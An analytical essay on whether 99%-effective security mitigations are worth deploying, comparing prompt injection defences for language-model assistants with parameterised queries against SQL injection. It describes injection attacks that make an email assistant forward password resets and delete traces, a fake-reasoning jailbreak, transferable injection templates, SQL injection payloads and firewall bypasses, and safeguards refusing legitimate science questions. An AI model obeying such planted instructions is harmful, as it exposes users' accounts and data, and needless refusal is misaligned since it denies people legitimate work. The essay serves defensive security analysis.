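# Is a security mitigation that blocks 99% of attacks worth deploying? Partial and complete defences

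## The argument that 99% is a failing grade

A security mitigation is any measure meant to make an attack on a computer system fail, succeed less often or do less damage. A few mitigations are complete defences, which defeat every attack of a certain kind if programmers apply them properly. Many more are partial, like spam filters and virus scanners, which stop most of what they target. Organisations routinely use partial mitigations, but security engineers disagree about how much they are worth. Since 2022, much of that disagreement has been about software built on large language models, the AI systems that read and write text.

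Simon Willison, a software developer who helped create the Django web framework and has worked as a security engineer, thinks blocking 99% of attacks is not enough. Willison (2025) rejects the argument, which he says comes up in every online conversation on the subject, that a mitigation that works 99% of the time is still worthwhile because no security fix comes with a 100% guarantee. His counterexample is the standard fix for SQL injection, an old attack on databases. He says the attack cannot work if he applies the fix correctly, and if he makes a mistake and somebody tells him, he can correct it and be fully protected again.

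Willison (2022), in *You can't solve AI security problems with more AI*, called a solution that works 99% of the time "no good", because attackers will look for the remaining 1% and find it. In a talk to developers the following spring, published as *Prompt injection explained, with video, slides, and a transcript*, Willison (2023) said that 99% is "a failing grade" in application security.

### The attacks

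SQL is the language in which programs give commands to most databases. Suppose a shop's website looks up orders by pasting whatever a visitor types into the gap in this command:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '___'`

If a visitor types `susan`, the database returns Susan's orders. If the visitor instead types `' OR '1'='1`, the input closes the quotation marks early and adds a condition that is always true, so the database returns everybody's orders. This is SQL injection, in which text meant as a value becomes part of the command. The fix Willison has in mind is the parameterised query, a database command whose structure the programmer sets before the program supplies the visitor's values.

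Prompt injection takes its name from that attack. A program combines a developer's instructions with text from another source, and the language model follows instructions that an attacker has planted in that text. In his 2023 talk Willison imagined an assistant called Marvin that reads and answers its owner's email. An attacker who knows only the owner's email address sends a message telling Marvin to search the mailbox for "password reset", forward whatever it finds, and delete the forwarded copies and the original message. If the model complies, the attacker can use the forwarded emails to get into the owner's other accounts.

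A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Willison describes one in his notes for June 2026, from work by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. The user asks for a guide to making cocaine and mentions wearing a green shirt. The user then writes, in the style of the model's own private reasoning, that policy allows such advice for anyone wearing green. Models such as gpt-oss-20b can mistake this text for their own reasoning and answer the request.

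Willison (2024) complains that people often say "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking, and the difference matters here. A jailbreaker is usually the user, attacking the developer's rules. In a prompt injection, the victim is typically an innocent user, and the attacker is a stranger who wrote something that the user's software later read. The comparison with SQL injection fits only prompt injection. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* (maxime.sh) reproduces Willison's definitions, under which an attack counts as prompt injection only if the application joins trusted text to untrusted text.

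The attacks a defence must withstand depend on the threat model, a statement of what the attacker can do, knows and wants. Marvin's attacker can send email, knows that an assistant will act on it, and wants passwords. Two people using the same product may need different threat models. In 2026 OpenAI released a setting called Lockdown Mode, which limits the network requests that a successful injection could use to send data out. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said that the setting is "not meant for everyone", as Willison reports. Stuckey recommended it to people whose identity, work or data puts them at higher risk, and for whom the protection is worth the loss of features.

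### The argument in four steps

Willison's essay, talk and note make the same argument in slightly different words. Set out in order, it runs:

1. A defence that stops 99% of attacks leaves some inputs that work.
2. An adversary will find those inputs.
3. Fixes exist that work every time when applied correctly.
4. It is therefore reasonable to demand such a fix.

The first premise needs little defence. The second matters most to the argument because it separates security from ordinary reliability. A part that fails one time in a hundred fails at random, whereas an attacker searches for the failure. Willison gave reasons in 2022 to think this search is easy when the target is a language model: anyone who can type English can compose an attack, and people quickly adapt attacks that others have published. A message that works once may also work against every copy of an assistant that runs on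 the same model.

Adding a second language model to detect injections does not obviously help either, because an attacker can try to manipulate that model too. The 2022 essay reproduces an attack by Marco Bueno that tells the main model to print "LOL" and then asks the injection detector to say that no injection took place.

Premise 3 contains two claims. The first, which is common ground, is that the parameterised query defeats every SQL injection when the programmer has used it properly. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, rejects Willison's comparison between SQL injection and prompt injection but agrees that with parameterised queries the database engine can never interpret the input as an instruction.

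The other claim is that mistakes in using the fix can be corrected more reliably than failures of an AI filter. Programmers do forget to use the fix, and attacks then succeed. But somebody can point to the faulty line, and the correction is, in Willison's account, clear, obvious and certain to work. When an attack gets past an AI filter, the developer can train the filter on that attack but cannot know whether others will still get through.

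The demand in step 4 is stronger in Willison's 2022 text than in his 2025 note. In 2025 he said only that he didn't find it unreasonable to *want* a fix that works 100% of the time when applied correctly. In 2022 he asked for "absolute guarantees" and suggested that developers should perhaps not build certain systems at all until a robust solution exists. He didn't say in either text that language models have such a solution. The database example behind premise 3 proves that complete defences exist somewhere in computing, but not that one exists for a model that must read hostile text. The argument therefore sets a standard without identifying a defence for language models that meets it. In 2022 Willison wrote that he did not know how to solve the problem and suspected that the AI companies would find it very hard.

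### Not sufficient, and not worth having

Willison keeps meeting the reply that no fix is guaranteed, so a 99% mitigation is worthwhile. Parameterised queries are a counterexample to the premise, but someone can accept this and still hold that 99% is better than nothing when nothing better is available. Willison is probably right that nobody's data would be safe if defences against SQL injection were only 99% effective. But if the best available defence had let one attack in a hundred through, few database administrators would have switched it off.

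Saying that a 99% mitigation is *not sufficient* is different from saying that it is *not worth having*. The first claim means that nobody should rely on the mitigation alone where a successful attack would do serious harm. It compares the protected system with a secure one, or with not building the system. The second claim means that the protected system is no better, once the mitigation's drawbacks are counted, than the same system without it. Steps 1 to 4 support the first claim. The second also requires the premise that a mitigation which fails the standard is not worth deploying, and Willison's texts don't argue for that.

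Some readers of the "failing grade" line conclude that a 99% defence is worthless. flyingpenguin's *OpenAI CISO Admits They Have Become the Theranos of AI*, a blog post attacking OpenAI's web browser, quotes the line and then calls guardrails that work 99% of the time "worthless" against adversaries who can probe for ever. That would be correct if every attacker persisted until something worked, persisting took almost no resources, and one success did all the possible damage. The mitigation would then do little more than delay the loss briefly. If any of these conditions is relaxed, the mitigation starts to prevent some of the harm.

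A mitigation may also not be worth deploying because of its side effects. A filter that blocks text resembling an injection will refuse to translate an article about prompt injection, such as Willison's own essay, as he pointed out. A filter can also make people complacent. When OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025 and promised overlapping layers of protection, Willison worried in *Prompt injection*, a series of posts on his weblog, that talk of "defense in depth" creates a false sense of security. He quotes with approval the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who observes that organisations take the absence of a successful attack as proof of a robust defence and relax their guard. If a company installs a 99% filter and, feeling safe, gives its assistant access to the payroll, it may end up worse off than with no filter and no payroll access. These objections are serious,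 but they depend on how particular people behave and what a particular filter breaks, and the 1% gap alone doesn't establish them.

Willison himself often declines to take the extra step. His 2022 essay that calls 99% "no good" also allows that for some applications "maybe 95% effective mitigations are good enough". He asks whether anybody cares if a user types something malicious and privately gets a strange answer back. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (June 2025), however, he criticised vendors whose products claim to catch 95% of attacks, and called 95% "very much a failing grade" for web application security. The two passages are compatible if the grade depends on what an attacker stands to gain. The 2022 allowance covers toys and private curiosities, while the products he criticised in 2025 promise to protect AI agents, which act on a user's behalf and may hold private data.

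By 2026 Willison was conceding more. Fernando Irarrázaval, a developer, had invited the public to send email to his AI assistant and make it leak a secret. About 2,000 people made some 6,000 attempts, which cost Irarrázaval $500 in model usage and got his Google account suspended, but nobody extracted the secret. Willison (2026) found this surprising, but wrote that it matched his impression that the work AI companies put into training their models to resist injection does appear to make the attacks "much harder to pull off". The result doesn't show how much that training contributed, since the assistant also had written rules against obeying email, a measure Willison had dismissed in 2023 as "prompt begging" and a waste of time. He would still not recommend a production system in which an injection could cause irreversible damage, because 6,000 failed attempts don't guarantee that a more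 sophisticated attacker would fail. He therefore judged the mitigation worth having but not sufficient, and in August he took much the same position on the auto mode of the coding tool Claude Code, an AI check on the agent's actions that he thought better than constant human approval but still not proven against injection.

### The case for deploying partial mitigations

People who defend 99% can argue from losses instead of claiming that no fix is ever guaranteed. A company wants to lose fewer records and less money, and complete defences matter to it only as a way to do that. Suppose that a thousand crude attacks reach it in a year, that each would succeed without the mitigation and cost $1,000, and that no attacker tries twice. A mitigation that stops 99% of them cuts the year's loss from $1 million to about $10,000, even though it fails Willison's standard.

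That reasoning depends heavily on the assumption that no attacker tries twice. The assumption amounts to denying premise 2 for most of the attackers a system meets, and the public record offers it some support. In August 2026 OWASP, a non-profit foundation that ranks software risks, put prompt injection first on its list for language-model applications for the third time running. But *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that OWASP also said the attack would not make the top ten on recorded incidents alone. If determined attackers were working through every exposed assistant, one would expect more recorded victims.

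OWASP argues that the low count in its own figures understates the danger of injection, because teams work hard to prevent it and few clean exploits reach a public database. That argument also supports the case for partial measures. If effort explains the low count, much of that effort must have gone into imperfect mitigations, and they must be preventing real losses. But the figures are not enough to determine whether attackers are being blocked, are going unnoticed or have yet to take much interest.

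The defenders' other argument is that for some systems there is no complete defence to wait for. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that OWASP's Ariel Fogel was still calling prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in June 2026. OpenAI doubts that a full solution will ever come. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2025), it compared prompt injection to scams and social engineering, which people try to reduce without expecting to eliminate. OpenAI also says it is continuing to strengthen its browser agent against new attacks.

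David C gives a technical reason for the pessimism. A database handles commands and values separately, so a fix can enforce the separation. A language model only predicts the next token, a small piece of text, from all the text so far, and has no built-in division between instructions and data. He concludes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be, and that the best hope is to make attacks less likely or less harmful. On this view, insisting on an equivalent of the parameterised query for language models leaves users exposed while they wait for something the current technology may be unable to provide.

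David C still warns readers about products that claim to "stop" prompt injection, and he says a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. Willison made nearly the same point in 2022, when he suggested that some systems should perhaps not be built. The two positions differ over an assistant that somebody has already decided to run. The choice then is between a partial mitigation and none, and premises 1 to 4 give no reason to choose none.

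## What the figure of 99% measures

A block rate is the share of attacks that a mitigation stops, so it depends on what the tester counts as one attack. That could be a text on a prepared list, an attempt, a person, a goal such as stealing a password, or a dollar of loss. The same mitigation can have very different block rates depending on which of these is counted.

### One filter, four scores

Suppose a company protects an email assistant with a filter that blocks incoming messages it classifies as hostile. The company hires 20 people to attack the assistant. Each sends 50 emails, ten for each of five goals. Four of the goals are minor, and each would cost the company $2,500 if achieved. The fifth is to change the bank account into which the company pays its largest supplier, and success would cost the company $90,000. Ten of the 1,000 emails get through, each from a different person, and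 all ten change the bank account.

| What the company counts | Total | Got through | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 1,000 | 10 | 99% |
| Goals | 5 | 1 | 80% |
| Attackers | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| Possible loss | $100,000 | $90,000 | 10% |

The filter blocks 99% of hostile emails but prevents only a tenth of the possible loss, because the emails it misses are the expensive ones.

Published results show similar gaps. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 prompt injection attempts against 13 models. Claude Opus 4.5 did best. Of about 12,000 attempts against it, 0.5% succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios (35%). More than 91% of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro failed, but at least one succeeded in every scenario. These figures don't describe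 a typical attacker, because the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity.

The figure also depends on what counts as a successful attack. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the model carried out the harmful action and did not mention it in its final reply. If an assistant forwarded a user's passwords and then said so, the attack would have counted as a failure.

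Researchers usually report the attack success rate, which is 100% minus the block rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that the name is misleading, because many studies count goals and treat a goal as met if any one of many attempts works. They discuss a jailbreaking study that reported 89% for its own method, with 392 responses allowed per harmful request, and 31% for a rival, with only one allowed. They also gave a Llama 2 model harmful requests without a jailbreak, 50 times each, with its output set to be unusually random. The model complied at least once for 83% of the requests, not far below the 88% that an earlier study had reported for its best jailbreak.

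A person, or more often another model, also has to judge which attacks worked. When successes are rare, small errors in judging can greatly distort the result. If the true success rate is 1% and the judge is right 99% of the time about both successes and failures, the measured rate will be about 2%, and half of the recorded successes will be mistakes. The judge's errors can also differ between systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both fail half the time, but a judge with 80% accuracy on each produces an attack success rate of 60% for one and 46% for the other.

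### The tester's inputs and the attacker's

A block rate is an average over inputs, so it needs a rule for how often each input occurs. Write D(x) for the probability that the tester picks input x, and let b(x) be 1 if the filter blocks x and 0 if it doesn't. Then

block rate = the sum of D(x) × b(x) over all inputs x.

Changing D changes the rate even if the filter stays the same. Suppose a filter blocks 90 of a tester's 100 attacks, for a score of 90%. If the tester adds 900 rewordings of one of the blocked attacks, and the filter blocks those too, the score rises to 99%.

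An attacker has no reason to draw inputs from D. If the attacker can find an x with b(x) = 0, they can send it every time, and the block rate against them is zero. A score of 99% measures the weight of the gap in the tester's sample, but it is weak evidence of how hard the gap is to find, which is the subject of premise 2 of Willison's argument. For this reason, Chouldechova and colleagues want testers to state a threat model that includes a probability distribution over attackers' goals, along with the attackers' resources and information.

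The choice of inputs made a large difference when AI4I (2026) tested three Anthropic models for jailbreaks. Disguises prepared in advance, such as ciphers and role-play, worked at most 0.2% of the time in roughly 50,000 attempts on each model. Nearly all the confirmed jailbreaks came from attacks in which a second model rewrote the prompt after each refusal. A static test, which uses only prepared attacks, would have scored each model at least 99.8%. Similar scores for other defences have fallen sharply once attackers adapted to those defences.

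A model's block rate also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reported, from Anthropic's own tests, that injections against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time. Anyone quoting a block rate for "Opus 4.6" therefore needs to specify the setting.

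Test conditions can also be harsher than ordinary use. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, participants could read the whole conversation before writing their injection, and they knew exactly which action they had to cause. The organisers had also asked vendors to switch off their additional filters. The paper therefore treats its rates as an upper bound on the models' vulnerability to a single injection, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

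### Repeated attempts

Even an attacker with no skill at searching will get past a 99% defence by trying often enough. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the chances of another. One attempt fails with probability 0.99. Two both fail with probability 0.99 × 0.99, and n all fail with probability 0.99^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

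1 − 0.99^n.

If each attack independently has a 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^n. At 100 attempts this is about 63%. Reaching a chance t of success takes n = ln(1 − t) / ln(0.99) attempts. The chance passes 50% at 69 attempts, 90% at 230 and 99% at 459. The result is the same whether one person tries 459 times or 459 people try once each.

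Cutting a defence's failure rate tenfold means an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts. Against a 99.9% defence, an attacker needs about 4,600 attempts for a 99% chance of at least one success. That could seriously hinder an attacker if each attempt costs money or risks arrest, but hardly at all if a script can send the emails for free.

### When attempts are not independent

Real attempts depart from independence in both directions. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, which used much stronger attacks than the average competition entry. A single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, the formula gives about a 38% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and 99% in a hundred. The benchmark found 33.6% and 63%.

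One likely reason is that some targets are much harder than others. Two filters could both block 99% of single attempts in different ways. Filter A gives every attempt on every target a 1% chance of success, while filter B lets through every attempt on one target in a hundred and blocks every attempt on the rest. After 459 attempts on each target, the attacker has broken about 99% of the targets behind A but still only 1% of those behind B. If the attacker learns nothing between attempts, variation between targets keeps the share broken below what the simple formula gives, because easy targets can fall only once and many attempts are spent on hard ones.

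A single-attempt score can therefore rank two defences in the wrong order. If filter B left five targets in a hundred open to every attack, its score would drop to 95%, but it would still protect far more targets than filter A against a persistent attacker.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, found that a jailbreak that makes small random changes to the text did worse than a rival on the first attempt against GPT-4.1-mini, but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. They model the chance of success as varying between harmful requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. In their model, the share of requests for which all N attempts fail shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α), much more slowly than 0.99^N, where α depends on how many requests are nearly immune.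 Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of about two percentage points, compared with twelve for a simpler method.

Attempts can also resemble one another. A thousand rewordings of "ignore your instructions" test a model's response to one idea, and if the idea fails, most of the rewordings probably will too. The 50,000 disguised prompts in the AI4I test achieved little given their number. When an attack did work, it usually succeeded within the first one or two rewrites, so rewriting the same prompt further didn't help much.

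Once somebody has found a bypass, attackers can copy it, so their attempts are no longer independent and are more likely to succeed. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the models they had originally beaten, many failed, but at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT families. An attacker with one of these attacks has a much better chance of success than the 0.5% measured for Opus 4.5 over all attempts.

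A bypass that works on one target can also work on others. One participant contributed all 63 versions of a template telling the model that it was inside a simulation with a control panel. With minimal changes, the template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The sampled attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. If thousands of companies run the same assistant, the attempts that matter to each company therefore include those made against the others.

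### What zero successes show

None of the roughly 6,000 emails in Irarrázaval's challenge extracted the secret. This doesn't prove that the true success rate is zero, but it limits how high the rate is likely to be. Surgeons have the same problem with complications they have not yet seen. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended a simple formula for them, now known as the rule of three. If an event has not happened in n cases, and n is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n.

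The rule follows from the formula for repeated attempts. If the true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no success in n independent attempts is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit is the value of p for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

For 6,000 emails the limit is 0.05%, or one success in 2,000. If the true rate were that high, the challenge would have had a 95% chance of producing at least one leak. By the same rule, a tester needs about 300 attempts without a success to claim with 95% confidence that a defence blocks 99% of attacks. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. The upper limit there is about 2.3%, so the result is impressive but doesn't by itself establish a 99% block rate.

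All of this assumes that future attempts will resemble the ones in the sample. In an evaluation that Anthropic published in August 2026, none of 720 injection attempts beat Claude Code's auto mode, which puts the upper limit on the success rate at about 0.4%. But within weeks, Willison reported that Johann Rehberger had a different kind of attack that he said worked 80% of the time.

After the first 4,000 emails to his assistant, Irarrázaval (2026) wrote in *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* that most senders made one-shot attempts. One person sent 20 variations in four minutes. He thought a patient attacker who exchanged 20 messages with the assistant would be more dangerous, because each reply reveals something. The challenge offered a prize of $1,000 (hackmyclaw, 2026), and somebody with a new attack that could empty real mailboxes would have had little reason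 to disclose it for that amount.

The emails weren't independent trials either. If each of the roughly 2,000 participants had only one idea, n is closer to 2,000 than to 6,000, and the limit rises to 0.15%. The assistant's behaviour also changed during the challenge. After a few hundred attacks it began skipping emails because they looked like more injection attempts, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. Around the five-hundredth email, it noted in its memory that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. An assistant in ordinary use that receives one hostile message among hundreds of legitimate ones doesn't have that volume of attacks to warn it.

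The limit also doesn't carry over to other systems. Irarrázaval's assistant ran on Opus 4.6, and 17.8% of single attempts succeeded against that model when it operated a graphical interface without safeguards. He suspected smaller models would have done worse on his test. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a report of zero harm to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for it. In the challenge, many people looked for it, but mostly briefly and through one channel.

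### What the filter blocks by mistake

Irarrázaval's assistant lost very little by being suspicious, because nearly all its mail was hostile, but the same suspicion can make an assistant useless in an ordinary inbox. A filter that blocks every message blocks 100% of attacks, so the block rate means little without the false-positive rate, the share of legitimate inputs that the filter blocks.

The importance of false positives depends on the base rate, the proportion of inputs that are hostile. Suppose a company's assistant receives 100,000 emails a month, of which ten are hostile. The filter catches 99% of hostile emails and wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate ones. On average, it will stop 9.9 of the ten attacks and block about 1,000 of the 99,990 legitimate emails. About 99 of every hundred blocked emails will be legitimate, and an employee who checks them will soon learn to expect a false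 alarm. The filter would have to wrongly block no more than about one legitimate email in 10,000 for even half of the blocked emails to be hostile.

This problem almost disappears in a test where most inputs are attacks. If the same filter received 6,000 hostile emails and 60 honest ones, it would stop 5,940 attacks and on average block fewer than one honest message. The catch rate and the false-positive rate are the same in both cases, but a company that judged the filter by the test would be surprised by how many honest messages it blocked in its first month of use.

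Safeguards against misuse have interfered with harmless requests in practice. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that redirect some requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that this happened on roughly 8% of the tasks in its index of economically useful work, mostly on science questions. Another firm, Vals AI, reported that the model refused nearly all its biology and cybersecurity questions. These were benchmark questions, not attempts at misuse, so people doing legitimate work in those fields would presumably have had the same problem.

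Whether a filter is worth deploying despite the emails it wrongly blocks depends on how much each kind of error costs. Suppose each successful attack on the company's inbox costs $1,000 and each wrongly blocked email costs $10 in delay and staff time. The 99% filter then saves $9,900 a month and costs about $10,000, so the company would do slightly better without it. A filter that caught only 90% of the attacks, but wrongly blocked one legitimate email in a thousand, would save $9,000 a month and cost about $1,000.

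## Defences that work for every input

A complete defence is a mitigation that, if its stated conditions hold, defeats every input in a defined class of attack. Anyone who claims to have one must specify the class of inputs, X, the harm that the attacker wants to cause, and the conditions, C. Write h(x) = 1 if input x causes the harm and h(x) = 0 if it doesn't. The defence is complete if

whenever C holds, h(x) = 0 for every x in X.

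A block rate of 100% is much weaker than a guarantee for every input, since it covers only the attacks in the tester's sample. There are too many possible inputs to test them all. An English keyboard can produce about 3.6 × 10^39 different strings of 20 characters. If only one in a trillion trillion of these got past a filter and did harm, attackers would still have more than 3,000 trillion to choose from. To know that a defence works for every input, an engineer has to reason from how it works.

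The engineer also has to define the class of attacks by what they do, not by what the defence catches. A filter that deletes every email containing "ignore previous instructions" is a complete defence against emails containing those exact words, but it is worth very little because, as David C points out, there are endless ways to rephrase an attack on a language model. In SQL injection, the harm is that a visitor's value changes the structure of a database command, and the class is every value a visitor could submit.

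### How a parameterised query works

PostgreSQL, a widely used database, accepts commands in two ways. In the simple one, a program sends text, and the server parses it (works out its grammatical structure) and runs it immediately. If the program has pasted a visitor's value into the text, the server parses that value along with the rest.

The other way, which PostgreSQL's *Message Flow* describes in detail, has three steps:

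1. The program sends the command with placeholders, written $1, $2 and so on, where the values will go. The server parses this text and stores the resulting structure.
2. The program sends the values in a separate message, one for each placeholder. The server attaches them to the stored structure without parsing them as SQL.
3. The program tells the server to run the command.

Programmers call the second step binding. Each value arrives with its length, so the server doesn't need a closing quotation mark to find where the value ends. The server usually plans how to search the tables after it receives the values, so a value can affect how fast the command runs, but it can't add a condition or a second command.

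Suppose a website checks logins with this command, and logs the visitor in as whichever user it returns:

`SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = '___' AND password = '___'`

(A real site should store a scrambled form of the password, but the attack is the same.) A visitor who doesn't know Tom's password types `guess` in the password box. In the name box the visitor types `tom' or '1'='1`, a hostile value that OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* uses as an example. If the program pastes both into the command, the server receives:

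`SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = 'tom' or '1'='1' AND password = 'guess'`

SQL groups conditions joined by AND before those joined by OR, so the server builds this structure:

```
OR
├── name = 'tom'
└── AND
    ├── '1' = '1'
    └── password = 'guess'
```

Tom's record satisfies the first condition under the OR, which is enough. The site logs the visitor in as Tom, whatever Tom's password is.

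If the program uses placeholders instead, the server has already built its structure before the visitor's values arrive:

```
AND
├── name = $1          ($1 is the text  tom' or '1'='1)
└── password = $2      ($2 is the text  guess)
```

The database now looks for a user whose entire name is `tom' or '1'='1`. It finds nobody, and the login fails.

The server built the query's structure from text that contained nothing from the visitor, so no value the visitor sends can alter it. This holds for every possible value, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Binding also has no false positives, because no part of the system tries to recognise attacks. A customer called O'Brien can log in normally, even though the name contains the same character that the attacker relied on.

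### Escaping

Escaping is an older fix that still sends the command and the values as one piece of text. Before pasting in a value, the program changes any characters that have a special meaning in SQL. A common method is to double each quotation mark, since SQL treats two in a row inside a quoted value as one ordinary quotation mark. The hostile name then becomes:

`name = 'tom'' or ''1''=''1'`

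The server parses this as a single value, and the login fails just as it does with binding.

In his 2022 essay, Willison counted correct escaping as a fix that is guaranteed to work, although he preferred parameterised queries. OWASP strongly discourages escaping and says it cannot guarantee that the method will prevent all SQL injection in every situation. Escaping is complete if the program that escapes a value and the program that parses it always agree on where the value ends, but this is hard for a programmer to check.

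Escaping can fail when the input is meant to be a number. MySQL's *Client Programming Security Guidelines* give the example of a command ending in `WHERE ID=234`, with no quotation marks around the number. If a visitor enters `234 OR 1=1`, there are no quotation marks to double, so escaping changes nothing and the server returns every row in the table. The guidelines recommend putting numbers in quotation marks too. They also warn that attackers can get past some older escaping functions with invalid characters in encodings that use several bytes per character.

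A programmer can also use an official escaping function as intended and still be exposed. Rapid7's *CVE-2025-1094* (2025) describes a flaw in how PostgreSQL's escaping functions and its command-line tool, psql, together handled invalid characters. When a program passed escaped text to psql, an attacker could inject SQL and then use psql to run operating-system commands. PostgreSQL's *CVE-2025-1094* lists four affected functions. Rapid7 found the flaw while studying attacks on BeyondTrust's remote-access products. In its tests, every successful attack on one BeyondTrust vulnerability also had to exploit the PostgreSQL flaw. PostgreSQL released a fix in February 2025.

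Some code that appears to use binding actually uses escaping. PDO, a standard database interface for the web programming language PHP, has a function for preparing commands that contain placeholders. With a MySQL database, PDO by default fills in the placeholders itself and sends the finished command as text. PT SWARM's *Hack the Elephant One Bite at a Time* shows the difference in the server's logs. With the default setting, the server recorded a single command ending in `id = '1'`. With native binding switched on, it recorded one step that prepared the command and another that ran it with the value.

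hashkitten (2025), in *A Novel Technique for SQL Injection in PDO's Prepared Statements*, found a way to exploit the default setting. The technique works when a program binds some values but also pastes an escaped column name into the command. PDO could treat a question mark inside that name as a placeholder and insert another of the visitor's values there, where its quotation marks no longer contained it. The attack failed with native binding. It also needed the pasted text, so a program that bound all its values and pasted in nothing from visitors was safe from it even with the default setting.

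The PDO case is relevant to Willison's 2022 request that AI vendors provide an interface with separate fields for instructions and untrusted input. Separate fields are not enough if the software behind them joins their contents back together, as happens with language models.

### Firewalls that look for hostile patterns

A web application firewall inspects requests to a website and blocks those that match patterns common in attacks. One rule might block any request with `DROP TABLE` in a form field. These firewalls are popular partly because a company can install one without changing the website's code, for instance as a stopgap while its programmers fix the site.

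A firewall with rules for SQL injection would probably stop `tom' or '1'='1`, a very well-known attack. But it has to infer from the request what the website and database will do with it, and an attacker can achieve the same effect with text that looks quite different. *Protecting Web Applications using a Multimodal AI-based System* (2026) reports a test of ModSecurity, an open-source firewall, at its default settings. A commercial security scanner sent 901 SQL injection inputs to a practice website, and the firewall missed 109 of them, about 12%. The default settings allow some misses to avoid blocking too many legitimate requests.

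A much larger test shows how far such figures depend on the choice of attacks. Karakoc and Yilmaz (2026), in *Adversarial SQL Injection Generation with LLM-Based Architectures*, compared seven programs that generate SQL injections, most of them built on language models. They generated 240,000 attack texts, discarded the invalid ones, and ran about 2.2 million tests against ten firewall configurations and a MySQL server. They then gave two of the generators eleven attacks from an earlier paper as starting examples and tested them again. Counting those two as separate generators, the share of attack texts that got through ranged as follows:

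| Firewall | Least successful generator | Most successful generator |
|---|---|---|
| ModSecurity, default | 0% | 50.2% |
| ModSecurity, stricter (level 2) | 0% | 1.0% |
| Coraza, default | 0% | 14.7% |
| Coraza, stricter (level 2) | 0% | 2.1% |
| Cloudflare | 7.3% | 49.5% |
| AWS WAF | 0% | 50.7% |
| WAF-Brain | 38.2% | 92.5% |
| CNN-WAF | 50.7% | 80.5% |

WAF-Brain and CNN-WAF are research prototypes that use machine learning, so their poor results may not apply to commercial machine-learning products. We can learn more from the results for ModSecurity and AWS. One generator got no attacks past either of them, so a tester who used only that generator would have given both a perfect score. Another generator got about half its attacks past each. The stricter settings of ModSecurity and Coraza blocked far more attacks than the defaults, but still let some through.

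Getting past a firewall doesn't prove that an attack would have worked. Karakoc and Yilmaz sorted 813 texts that one generator had got past ModSecurity's default settings and found that 11.2% were malformed. Another 29.3% were conditions that are always true, such as `OR 1=1`, which they classed as no real threat. That classification seems too generous to the firewall, since a condition of this kind logged a stranger in as Tom. Malformed texts also don't explain the success of the generator that got half its attacks past ModSecurity and AWS, because 98% of its output ran successfully on the MySQL test server.

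An attacker can also get past a firewall without disguising the attack. In *WAFFLED*, Akhavani, Jabiyev and colleagues (2025) used simple attacks that firewalls would normally block, and changed only the parts of the request around them. For example, when a browser submits a form, it can separate the fields with a marker, which it announces at the top of the request. In one attack, the request announced a false marker and also gave the real one in two pieces. The firewall used the false marker, so it never inspected the field containing the attack. The website's software joined the two pieces, as an internet standard allows, and read the field normally.

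Akhavani and colleagues sent 373,670 altered requests through five firewalls to small test applications. They counted a bypass only if the application's software could read the request and recover the attack text, because firewalls let through many broken requests that no website could process. They found 1,207 bypasses after removing duplicates. They write in the abstract that these covered all five firewalls, but they list none against AWS in their results. They also built a tool that rewrites requests in a standard form or rejects them, and it stopped every bypass they found.

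Firewalls and escaping can both fail because one program has to predict how another will interpret the same text. Binding avoids this problem because the database server never interprets the value as part of a command. If a website binds all its values, a SQL injection that gets past the firewall still fails at the database.

### What the guarantee leaves out

A parameterised query protects only the structure of one command. If somebody steals Tom's password and logs in with it, the parameterised query finds Tom's record and the site lets the thief in. If a customer changes order number 1041 in a web address to 1042, the query will fetch a stranger's order unless the program also checks who owns it. OWASP warns about this second case, in which the value is valid but the customer has no right to use it.

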